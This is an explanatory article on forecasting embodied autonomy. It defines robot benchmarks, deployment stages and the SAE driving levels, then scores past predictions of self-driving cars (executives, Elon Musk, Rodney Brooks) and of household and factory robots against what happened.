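# Forecasting when robots will work on their own: past predictions and benchmark trends

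## What is being forecast

Forecasts of robot autonomy are predictions of when machines will drive, handle objects and do housework without a person controlling them. The general name for this ability is embodied autonomy, which means that a machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in the physical world on its own.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, counts a robot as autonomous only if it can perceive, decide and act without human control. That excludes the large majority of industrial robots, which follow a script or a remote operator. An arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, for example, makes no decisions. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its facilities, most of them with limited autonomy, so the number of robots a company owns is poor evidence of progress in autonomy.

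### Driving, moving about and handling things

Movement, whether across a hospital floor, along a pavement or over the seabed, is the most mature part of embodied autonomy. It is well ahead of manipulation, which means grasping, moving, assembling or handling objects in other ways. Rivière and Denain give three reasons: small position errors rarely matter to a robot that is only travelling, it has no contact forces to manage, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real machine more reliably. For example, a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without harm, but an error that large matters when it reaches for a glass.

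Driving is a form of moving about, but speed and other road users make it a separate forecasting problem. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is when something goes wrong, but a car on a motorway often can't do so safely, so forecasts about cars depend largely on how rare serious failures are. Even so, automated driving is ahead of automated housework. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes robots as still struggling in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of autonomous vehicles, which are already deployed at mass scale.

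Housework combines these abilities. To take out the rubbish, a robot has to close a bag, carry it through a door and find the outdoor bin. A forecast for the whole chore can be no earlier than the forecast for its hardest step, which in a home is nearly always manipulation.

### How a robot policy is trained and run

A robot's policy is the trained program that turns its sensor readings into movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task through the robot by remote control (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). A single task can require hundreds of demonstrations, according to the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A general-purpose policy needs far more data.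 π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. This training produces a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. These models typically compute only a few times a second, but the robot needs commands tens of times a second, so the model predicts a short run of future movements at once, called an action chunk. In the better systems, the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. Each new chunk uses fresh camera images, so a good policy can detect that the cup has slipped and try again.

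Other designs have appeared in the past year or so. World-action models start from a video generator and predict the coming camera frames along with the robot's movements. General language models that are not robot policies can also control an arm. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 models plan the task, then write and run control code. A language model can also supervise a vision-language-action model. Anthropic tested this and found that the pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, except on tasks that model could not do by itself, where the strongest supervisors helped.

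Whatever the design, the demonstrations come from particular kitchens, cups and robots. Transfer means doing the task with objects, rooms or robots that were not in the training data. How much transfer a robot needs depends on where it works. A warehouse operator can arrange the building around the robot and keep it that way, but a household buys new pans and moves the furniture, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time. Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck to wider use and tell readers of demonstrations that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed."

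### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which researchers use to compare systems. Many robot benchmarks run only in simulation. A typical example is LIBERO, the most widely reported benchmark for vision-language-action models. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes how it works. The simulation contains a single robot arm. The policy receives a written instruction, images from one camera facing the scene and another on the arm's wrist, and the arm's readings of its own position. It returns seven numbers that move, rotate, and open or close the gripper. This repeats until the attempt ends, and a test written in advance for each task determines whether the arm succeeded.

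Researchers can score an image recognition program against a stored set of labelled pictures. In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, a working roboticist explains why this method fails for robots. Small errors in movement accumulate and lead to different situations. Good policies recover from these errors, but a recording can't test this because it doesn't react to what the robot does. Testers therefore need either a simulator or a real robot. In a simulator, they have to set the friction, masses and contacts by hand, and the simulation will still lack sensor noise and get some contacts wrong. Physical trials avoid those faults but are slow and expensive, partly because someone has to put everything back after each attempt. They also measure the policy and the machine together, and sensor placement, motor type and heat build-up often affect the outcome more than the policy does.

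The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that a robot completes. Many benchmarks also give partial credit. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which puts four simulated benchmarks on one scale, counts a full success as 1 and gives a failed attempt credit for its progress where the benchmark records it. The two kinds of score can differ widely. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts to clear a table, finishes four and gets exactly halfway in the other six. Its success rate, the figure a buyer would want, is 40%, while its average score with partial credit is 70%.

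Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best systems and so stops being useful. Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. By this definition, the best robot may still fail nearly half the time on a saturated benchmark, whereas roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots picking items in real warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. Researchers need a harder test once a benchmark is saturated, but the skill it measures may still be too unreliable to sell.

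When tasks vary in length, a tester can also report a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A robot with a 50% time horizon of ten minutes completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, even if it spends an hour on each.

### The deployment ladder

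Benchmark scores describe performance on a test. To describe how far a task has moved into the world, Rivière and Denain sort tasks into five stages, which make a convenient ladder:

1. Early research stage. Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
2. Significant limits in lab. Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints, and real use is not close.
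3. Validated in lab. Robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so a company could consider real use.
4. Pilot deployment. Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
5. Production deployment. Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the safety and quality standards of the trade.

In February 2026, flat-pack furniture assembly was on the lowest rung and warehouse picking on the highest. Each rating is for the best robot of any shape, doing the task exactly as Rivière and Denain worded it. The wording can decide the rating. Chefs already use a robot to grill meat, but cooking is on the lowest rung because their task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

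A task can reach the top rung with a single serious commercial deployment, and the robot does not have to handle new surroundings if its own never change. The ladder also has no rung for remote help. Rivière and Denain leave teleoperated robots out of their count, but some of the autonomous robots they rate as deployed still work under human monitoring.

### Who is helping the machine

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives occasional advice or commands to a machine that otherwise acts by itself. A fully autonomous robot acts without either kind of help. A short video of a robot watering a plant can look the same in all three cases, and Rivière and Denain judged that one company's plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous.

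SAE International, an engineering body, drew the most careful line for cars between remote assistance and remote driving in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In one example, a driverless car stops because something in its lane looks too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. This is remote assistance, because the car still does all the driving. If the person steers or brakes in real time, it is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. The standard avoids the word "teleoperation", which different writers use for different things. AVSC (2023), an industry group that publishes guidance on automated vehicles, similarly describes remote assistance as suggestions from afar without direct control.

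The intervention rate is how often a person must step in, per mile, per hour or per task. The same rate can mean different things at two companies if one counts every question to a remote assistant and the other counts only the times a person took the controls.

SAE International also defined the levels of driving automation used in many forecasts. At Level 0 the person does everything. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with speed, steering or both, and the driver has to supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4 the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, without relying on a person to take over. At Level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a typical driver could. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*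 separates Levels 3 and 4 by why you must drive if prompted, which is "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3 and only "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4.

Two features of this scheme make old forecasts hard to check. First, a level is based on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not on a test of its performance. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver is at the wheel, ready to take over. Second, the conditions in which a Level 4 system must work can be very limited. SAE International points out that Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed courses at airports for decades. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" would therefore have been true years before it was made, unless the forecaster also specified the roads.

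### The events a forecast can name

"Robots will do X by year Y" could refer to any of several events, which may be many years apart. The right-hand column below gives example years for a hypothetical robot that loads dishwashers.

| Event | What has to happen | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | A robot completes the task without teleoperation, if only once and in its maker's own kitchen | 2028 |
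| First paid service | A customer pays for the work; a safety driver or minder may still be present | 2030 |
| Service with no one on board | The company takes away the safety driver or minder; remote staff may still help | 2033 |
| Service with no remote help | Nobody advises or controls the machine from a distance while it works | 2037 |
| Mass use | A large share of the possible customers have it, here one household in ten | 2040 |

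Suppose that in 2025 an engineer and an investor each told a newspaper that robots would load our dishwashers by 2030. The engineer meant that a robot would do it in a demonstration, and a 2028 video showed one doing so. The investor meant that one household in ten would have such a robot, which didn't happen until 2040. The engineer was right and the investor was wrong, but the engineer didn't necessarily understand robotics better, because they were predicting different events. A reader who judged both forecasts by the video would wrongly conclude that the investor was right, and one who judged both by household sales would wrongly conclude that the engineer was wrong.

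Cautious companies usually reach these events in the order shown in the table, but the order can vary. For example, a company may offer free rides with no staff on board before it charges for any rides. Progress also varies by place, so a service may have reached every event but the last in one suburb and none of them in the next country.

Mass use also depends on factories, parts and prices, which have little to do with robots' skill. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly factories could build robots if they became able to do most manual work. A company can copy a program overnight, but it has to manufacture every robot. A forecast of mass use can therefore be wrong even if the forecaster was right about what robots would be able to do.

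Some forecasts instead state that an event will not happen before a given year. A sceptic might have said in 2025 that robots would not load dishwashers before 2035. In the invented case, this no-earlier-than prediction is right for mass use but wrong by five years for paid service. Such predictions have an advantage, because an event that comes late or never can't prove them wrong. Anyone who says "not before 2100" will probably not be proved wrong for a long time. To compare sceptics with enthusiasts fairly, a scorer has to consider both how close the event came to the named year and whether it came before or after.

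## How forecasts of self-driving cars turned out

At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised self-driving cars by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair. Most of the forecasts that people still argue about were made from 2012 to 2017, when car makers, their suppliers and technology companies were announcing dates for self-driving cars. Nearly all of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can now be checked.

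The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done much of the checking of these forecasts. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Every 1 January since 2019, he has published a scorecard of dated predictions, both his own and other people's. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) includes the General Motors dates and credits Peter Norton's book *Autonorama* for them.

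### The executives' dates

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a slide of twenty forecasts, mostly by car and technology executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as fulfilled.

Brooks copied the slide in March 2017 from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a website that still has the longer entries. Twenty-one of those entries match the counts Brooks gave in earlier years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), for example, he counted 21 forecasts, of which twelve had expired, three were due in 2021 and no others were due before 2024. Nineteen of the 21 forecasts therefore appear to have been due by the end of 2025, which would make Brooks's latest count off by one. The table below lists all 21. The last column gives the number of years from each due date to the end of 2026, based on Brooks's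 verdict that none has come true.

| Who and when | Event | Due | Years overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental, 2012 | The supplier makes fully autonomous driving available | 2025 | 1 |
| Nissan (Carlos Ghosn), 2013 | Driverless cars reach showrooms | 2020 | 6 |
| Insurance Information Institute (Robert Hartwig), 2013 | Truly autonomous cars populate US roads | 2028–2032 | Not due |
| Nissan (Andy Palmer), 2013 | Consumers can buy a fully autonomous Nissan that handles city traffic | 2020 | 6 |
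| Daimler (Dieter Zetsche), 2014 | Fully autonomous cars, perhaps with no steering wheel, could be on the market | 2025 | 1 |
| Jaguar Land Rover (Wolfgang Epple), 2014 | Fully autonomous driving "for Jaguar and Land Rover" | 2024 | 2 |
| Audi (Stefan Moser), 2014 | The next A8 drives itself with full autonomy | 2017 | 9 |
| Ford (Mark Fields), 2015 | Fully autonomous cars on the market, from any maker | 2020 | 6 |
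| Uber (Travis Kalanick), 2015 | Uber's fleet is driverless | 2030 | Not due |
| US transport secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | 1 |
| Tesla (Elon Musk), 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas ready, then approved | 2018, 2021 | 8, 5 |
| Toyota, 2015 | First models that drive themselves on highways | 2020 | 6 |
| Baidu (Andrew Ng), 2016 | A large number of self-driving cars on the road | 2019 | 7 |
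| Ford (Raj Nair), 2016 | Level 4 cars on the market | 2020 | 6 |
| Volkswagen (Johann Jungwirth), 2016 | First self-driving cars on the market, from any maker | 2019 | 7 |
| General Motors (Richard Holman), 2016 | Self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | 6 |
| BMW (Harald Krüger), 2016 | BMW launches a self-driving electric car | 2021 | 5 |
| Ford (Mark Fields), 2016 | Ford supplies ride services with cars that have no wheel or pedals | 2021 | 5 |
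| Delphi and Mobileye, 2016 | A Level 4 system on sale for use in many cars | 2019 | 7 |
| nuTonomy, 2016 | Driverless taxis in Singapore, then in ten cities | 2018, 2020 | 8, 6 |
| Audi (Scott Keogh), 2017 | An Audi that really drives itself | 2020 | 6 |

The median forecast was for five years ahead and is now six years overdue, counting the later date where a forecaster gave two. The four forecasts for ten or more years ahead are only one or two years overdue, mostly because their dates have only just passed.

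A fair judge could be more generous than Brooks. Several of these people didn't say who would build the car, or that a private buyer could own one. In October 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a taxi service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks refused to count it because Waymo had remote overseers. The service was also tiny, and Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of that year. Under SAE International's definitions, however, a car that receives remote advice can still be Level 4. If a judge accepts that, and also counts selling rides as being on the market, then Holman and Nair were right about 2020, and Zetsche was right too, because he said only that such cars "could be" available by 2025, and by then Waymo was running taxis in five American cities.

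Four more rows are debatable:

- Fields's five years ran out in February 2020, eight months before the Chandler service opened to everyone.
- Jungwirth is right about 2019 only if a Waymo service for selected riders counts.
- The transport secretary's forecast depends on how many countries make up "all over the world".
- Epple's is the oddest case. Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in its fleet by May 2025, so self-driving Jaguars did exist, but Waymo supplied the self-driving.

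Toyota forecast only highway driving, so a judge would first have to decide whether a car that its driver must supervise is enough.

The other eleven forecasts were wrong under any interpretation, usually because a company didn't sell what it had said it would. The Audi A8's planned design fell short even before the car went on sale. IMD's *The state of the autonomous road race* describes the car, which Audi's parent company unveiled in 2017, as a planned Level 3 model, so it would still have needed a driver ready to take over.

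One of the closest forecasts isn't on the slide. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company would have driverless cars on the market by 2018. If taxi rides count, he was off by about two years. His forecast is one of the last on the website's list, and Brooks has said that a couple of entries at the end wouldn't fit on the slide.

### Elon Musk's forecasts

Musk has only one row in the table, but he has made a new forecast about Tesla's cars every year from 2014 to 2026. These are his own statements, one for each year.

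| Said in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Owners can sleep while the car drives, with approval two or three years later | 2019–2020 |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | End of 2017 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 |
| May 2017 | The same crossing, still on schedule | End of 2017 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving | 2019 |
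| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 |
| December 2020 | Level 5 | 2021 |
| December 2021 | Level 4 | 2022 |
| January 2022 | Tesla's software drives more safely than a person | 2022 |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | 2023 |
| October 2024 | Driving without supervision in Texas and California | 2025 |
| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | 2025 |
| December 2026 | Driving without supervision works everywhere on Earth | 2027 |

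In 2014, Elon Musk forecast that self-driving cars were five or six years away. By the end of 2015 his forecast was two years, and since late 2016 it has usually been about a year or less. When a date passed, he pushed the forecast back by roughly another year. In May 2019 he was still promising a self-driving trip to New York, and said it would happen that year. In August 2023 he jokingly called himself "the boy who cried FSD", referring to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driving software. He then forecast that the software would be better than a human by the end of the year.

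The forecast of a million robotaxis is the easiest to check. In 2019, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020, but Tesla had none on the road by then.

Musk's forecast of October 2024 came closest. Brooks noted in his scorecard (2025) that Musk had predicted the same milestone for the following year eleven years in a row. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, but with an employee in the front seat, and paying customers still had an employee with them at the end of the year. In October 2025 Musk forecast 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he changed this to a doubling of the fleet, which Brooks put at about 60 cars. By November 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers in several Texan cities with no one supervising in the car, so the Texas half of the 2024 forecast came true about a year late. In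 the San Francisco Bay Area, supervisors are still on board.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was "99% confident" that driving without supervision would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. He would be "shocked" if it didn't, the Austrian magazine trend reported in *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). He also said that availability would depend on regulators. In January 2022, he had also used the word "shocked" about that year's goal.

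That last condition makes the new forecast hard to score. Outsiders can see only whether a car carries people with nobody supervising it, so if a country's regulator refuses permission, Musk can say that the software would have worked there. He also separated readiness from approval in 2014 and 2015. Tesla would also have to change a lot in one year. Its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, runs only inside fixed areas, according to Ehsan, and the version of the software that Tesla sells in nine EU countries needs a supervising driver. Musk told the same meeting that Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely (*Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

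Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how much to discount the 99%. It puts the chance of success on the next try at (successes + 1) / (tries + 2), so eleven yearly forecasts with no success give 1/13, or about 8%. This is surely too low, because Tesla now has cars on the road with no one in them, and in most of those eleven years it had none. But raising the estimate from 8% to 99% would take much stronger evidence than a year of service in parts of a few American cities.

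### How Brooks's own predictions did

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, in reaction to forecasts like the executives'. They come in three forms. "NET 2025" means that something will happen no earlier than 2025, "BY 2031" means that it will happen by 2031, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Each January he marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2021 he refused to accept the pandemic as an excuse for missed dates, arguing that forecasts are too early because forecasters underestimate the unexpected.

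Brooks's dates follow a rule of thumb. If engineers have shown a technology only in prototypes, it is still a long way off, but if companies already use some version of it at scale, the full version may come fairly soon. Driverless cars were at the prototype stage. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, and thirty years later nobody was making money from driverless cars. Brooks therefore made predictions about "viable sustainable businesses" and did not count demonstrations.

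Most of Brooks's driving predictions whose dates have passed have held. He said no major American city would have driverless taxis, even with fixed stops and limited hours, before 2022. Chandler doesn't count because it is a suburb, and he wrote up his own rides with nobody in the front seats in 2022, in *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (Brooks, 2022). His later scorecards give the date as 2021, although he says he has never changed the dates. This slip makes the prediction slightly easier to satisfy, but it held either way. He said there would be no such services in ten major cities before 2025, and Waymo was in three when that year began. He also said no driverless vehicles would deliver packages in a big city before 2023, and he found none.

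Brooks has already counted another of his predictions as correct, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he reasoned that Waymo expected to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Counting the prediction as correct this early seems reasonable.

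Two of Brooks's other predictions held only because the things they described have not appeared. He expected motorway lanes reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. He now thinks both dates were too optimistic. He also predicted that the first large city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area would do so no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. The 2027 date is nearly certain to hold, but he says the 2031 deadline is "in grave danger". It is the only one of his driving dates that a delay can prove wrong.

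The columnist Michael Hiltzik reviewed Brooks's whole list and concluded that the predictions had "held up very well" (Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). That is fair for most of the driving predictions, but Hiltzik relied on Brooks's own scoring, and a year later Brooks had to score a prediction that was much harder to judge.

### Whether a car with remote staff is driverless

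In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032, even in a restricted area. In 2024 people in San Francisco were taking Waymos across the city with nobody in the front seats. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that this "looks and feels like" the service he had described, eight years early. Rather than mark the prediction as wrong, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the predicted event but still depend on people behind the scenes.

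He has two objections. The smaller one is that pick-up and drop-off aren't truly unrestricted, because a Waymo chooses where to stop and sometimes leaves him half a block from his house in the rain.

Self-driving cars still rely on remote staff. In 2025 Brooks cited reports that these staff send a car advice every one to two miles, and a year later his figure was every few miles. The companies don't publish the number. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some of them asked a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. By July 2026 Brooks was counting three groups of helpers: agents who talk to passengers, staff who can send a car commands, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open.

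Critics accuse Brooks of changing his criteria. In a Hacker News thread about his scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter called sashank_1509 argued that the bar was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. The commenter had heard from friends that staff stepped in less than once every 100 miles, and expected Brooks to object even if the figure were 1,000. A column on ArcaMax contrasts Brooks's complaint with Waymo's description of its technology as "always in control from pickup to destination".

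SAE International's Level 4 allows remote assistance, so Brooks was wrong to write that remote commands fall short of what Level 4 promises.

The charge that Brooks changed his criteria after Waymo succeeded is partly right. In his first scorecard (2019), nearly two years before Waymo's Chandler service opened to the public, he had already written that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". But "operating" a car sounds like driving it from a distance, and by 2021 he was applying a stricter test, which ruled out services whose remote staff might only watch or advise. In July 2026 he relaxed that test for his prediction about 50 cities, where the change did not count against him.

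His original post contains a better defence than the one he usually gives. The predictions were about businesses that make money, and there is no good evidence that Waymo was one by 2024. Hiltzik called it a "money pit" for its owner in January 2024, and its annualized revenue was only about $350 million at the end of 2025.

The 2032 date was therefore wrong by about eight years as a forecast of taxis with no one on board, but it has not been proved wrong as a forecast of taxis that need no remote help. The same definition has to apply to the executives' forecasts. If cars that use remote help don't count, none of the nineteen executive forecasts came true and Brooks made no clear error. If they do count, at least three of the nineteen came true, and Brooks made one of the largest errors in either list.

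### How far to trust these scores

Brooks comes out ahead partly because he mostly predicted that things would happen no earlier than a given date, and he has asked whether he deserves credit for the lanes and garages that nobody tried to build. It is fairer to compare both sides' dates for a single event. San Francisco had driverless taxis by 2024 at the latest, so Ford's date of 2021 was at most about three years early, although the cars weren't Fords. Brooks's date for a service that let riders choose their stops freely was eight years late, so Ford was closer. The enthusiasts were much further off on self-driving cars that people could buy, which Nissan and Audi had promised, and Brooks gave no date for those.

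The nineteen misses don't show that executives are always wrong, because they are closer to one mistaken belief that many people shared than to nineteen separate mistakes. Ford made three of the forecasts, and Nissan and Audi made two each. Eight were for 2020, and Holman was openly reporting what most people in the industry thought.

People are also less likely to collect modest forecasts, some of which were about right. Chris Urmson, who worked on self-driving cars at Google before founding the company Aurora, gave one in a 2019 Slate interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* He expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and thought it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere. The first part was about right, since Waymo alone had 1,500 cars less than a year after the five years were up.

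Executives are also not a sample of experts, since they have products and shares to sell. Brooks remarked that the prediction of a million robotaxis had certainly helped Tesla's share price. *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge* (2018) describes a tournament that collected forecasts in a better way. Nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on specific questions about the car industry, including autonomous vehicles. They gave probabilities and in many cases their reasons, so their forecasts can be scored without guessing what they meant.

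In the same Hacker News thread, the commenter qznc suggested that Brooks put his predictions on a public forecasting site such as Metaculus. Brooks would then have had to settle the wording in advance, and someone else would have decided whether a Waymo with remote staff counted as driverless.

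## How forecasts of household robots and robot hands turned out

Forecasts of household robots have mostly been vaguer than those from car companies. An executive's promise of a car with no pedals by 2021 described the product, but governments that promised a robot in every home usually didn't say what the robot would do. Much of the scoring therefore depends on what counts as a robot.

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

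Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work that a man can do". People usually date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960, which makes its deadline 1980.

Robots were rare when Simon wrote. In the late 1950s, Ford's manufacturing chief looked at the plans for the Unimate, the first industrial robot, and said the company could use two thousand "tomorrow". According to The New York Review of Books, he didn't order them, and the maker had sold no more than thirty by 1964. Factories had many more robot arms by 1980, but they repeated fixed motions and could do only a tiny part of the work people do.

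The rest of Simon's passage has proved much more accurate than the sentence people quote. He expected people and machines to divide work by comparative advantage, with each doing the jobs at which it is relatively best, even if the machine could do them all. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that need "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, and in some face-to-face services. Flat-pack furniture assembly, on the lowest rung of Rivière and Denain's ladder, is one such job. Simon was right about which work would stay with people longest, though the date he gave passed 46 years ago.

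Other forecasters were more careful or more specific. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". That range is too wide to use for planning, and nobody can prove it wrong before 2478.

Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* predicted that by 2000 household robots would wash dishes, vacuum, clean windows, cut the grass and get rid of the rubbish. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute also imagined mechanical arms that would take out the food chosen for the week, cook it and serve it. By 2000 a few companies sold robot lawn mowers, and iRobot's Roomba followed in 2002, so the forecast was about right for mowing and two years early for vacuuming. Dishwashers were common, but a person had to load them. Robot cooks are still not a common household product.

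### A robot in every Korean home

In the 2000s, several official bodies predicted when households would have robots. The Korea Herald (2003) reported that Japan's Mitsubishi Research Institute expected sales to begin in earnest in 2010 and every household to own at least one robot by 2020. South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication then adopted a similar goal as policy, backed by more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists.

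Reports differed on when the ministry expected a robot in every household. Onishi (2006) reported in *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* that the ministry expected this to happen between 2015 and 2020, while Oh Sang Rok, who managed the project, had a personal goal of 2010. A few months later, *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) gave the ministry's target as 2020. The following January, an article by Bill Gates gave it as 2013.

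The ministry wanted cheap machines that would get most of their intelligence over the internet. It planned to test five types of wheeled robot, priced at $1,000 to $2,000, that would clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors. People would control half of them by mobile phone, so even a completely successful test would not have shown that the robots could work on their own. Oh said an earlier trial in 64 homes had "mixed results". One networked robot, Jupiter, was two feet tall, recognised faces, recited a nursery rhyme and danced. Kim Mun Sang, who directed a robotics centre of about 500 scientists, told Onishi that such robots lacked a "killer app" and that conditions would not be ripe for another five to ten years.

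All four dates passed without a robot of this kind in every Korean home. Smithsonian magazine's *A Visit to Seoul Brings Our Writer Face-to-Face With the Future* describes a visit to a Korean robotics institute a few years before the last deadline, where the writer saw exoskeletons, robot pets and toy humanoids. Even if a robot vacuum counts, many Korean households didn't own one in 2020.

Forecasts of market size went wrong in a related way. In 2003, estimates of the service-robot market in 2010 ranged from $20 billion (a Japanese industry federation) to $70 billion (Korea's commerce ministry). Such a large gap in forecasts only seven years ahead suggests that the forecasters had not agreed on what people would buy.

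### Bill Gates and the robot vacuum

Gates (2007), in *A Robot in Every Home*, compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s. He wrote that nobody could say when, or even if, the industry would take off, and the dates in the article come from others, such as the Korean ministry. People often remember the article as a failed prediction anyway, partly because of its title.

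Gates expected most robots to be specialised devices, so unlike the humanoids in films that people probably wouldn't call them robots. An illustration showed separate machines for cleaning floors, mowing the lawn, folding laundry, watching the house and dispensing food and medicine. Robot floor cleaners and mowers are now ordinary products. Laundry-folding robots, the only ones in the illustration that have to handle soft objects of every shape, are not. Gates listed grasping objects of different sizes, textures and fragility among the unsolved problems, and hoped that cheaper computing and sensors would help solve it. Both became far cheaper, but grasping is still the main difficulty nineteen years later.

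Robot vacuums have been the most successful household robots. iRobot alone has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to Brooks, its co-founder. In Korea, $500 robot vacuums were already popular wedding presents in 2006. By then, the maker of Jupiter had sold about 100 networked robots, mostly to universities and research institutes.

A vacuum robot succeeds largely because it doesn't have to grip anything, since suction picks up the dirt. It can clean a missed patch the next day, and it can bump a chair leg without breaking anything. Its maker could also leave out whatever was too difficult, including stairs, and customers still bought it.

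The robot vacuum therefore fits some forecasts but not others. It matches Gates's description of specialised devices and does one of the five chores on Time's list. It would also count towards a robot in every home if enough homes had one. It does not fulfil Simon's forecast, or the forecast of Korean robots that would read to children and look after pets. It also did not lead to other home robots as quickly as people expected. When the toy-robot maker Anki closed in 2019, the journalist Evan Ackerman asked how any consumer robotics company could succeed with something other than drones and vacuums.

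### Baxter and the flexible factory robot

Brooks has also made optimistic predictions. In September 2012 his company Rethink Robotics launched Baxter, a two-armed factory robot with a screen for a face. Rethink said at the launch that Baxter had "common sense", that an ordinary worker could teach it a task in under 30 minutes, and that it could be at work within an hour of delivery. Baxter was priced at $22,000, and shipments were due to begin that October. Because these claims described a finished product, they could be tested almost immediately.

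Scientific American reported that Brooks hoped to sell Baxter to the 300,000 small and medium-sized American manufacturers that had never been able to justify buying a robot. At the launch, a sceptical Robohub writer noted that Baxter had a two-fingered plastic gripper, could lift five pounds and couldn't drive a screw, which seemed a basic job for a shop assistant.

MIT Technology Review's *Rethinking the Manufacturing Robot* (2015) reports that Rethink had sold "several hundred" Baxters. That is fewer than one for every 300 of the firms it was aimed at. Baxter was good at taking things off a conveyor belt, but it couldn't do many of the jobs that manufacturers wanted to automate, such as placing a circuit board in a testing machine, waiting, and taking it out again. If the board is slightly out of position, the test fails. To handle such jobs, Rethink built Sawyer, a stiffer and more precise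 robot with a single arm, which used force sensing to guide its movements into the machine.

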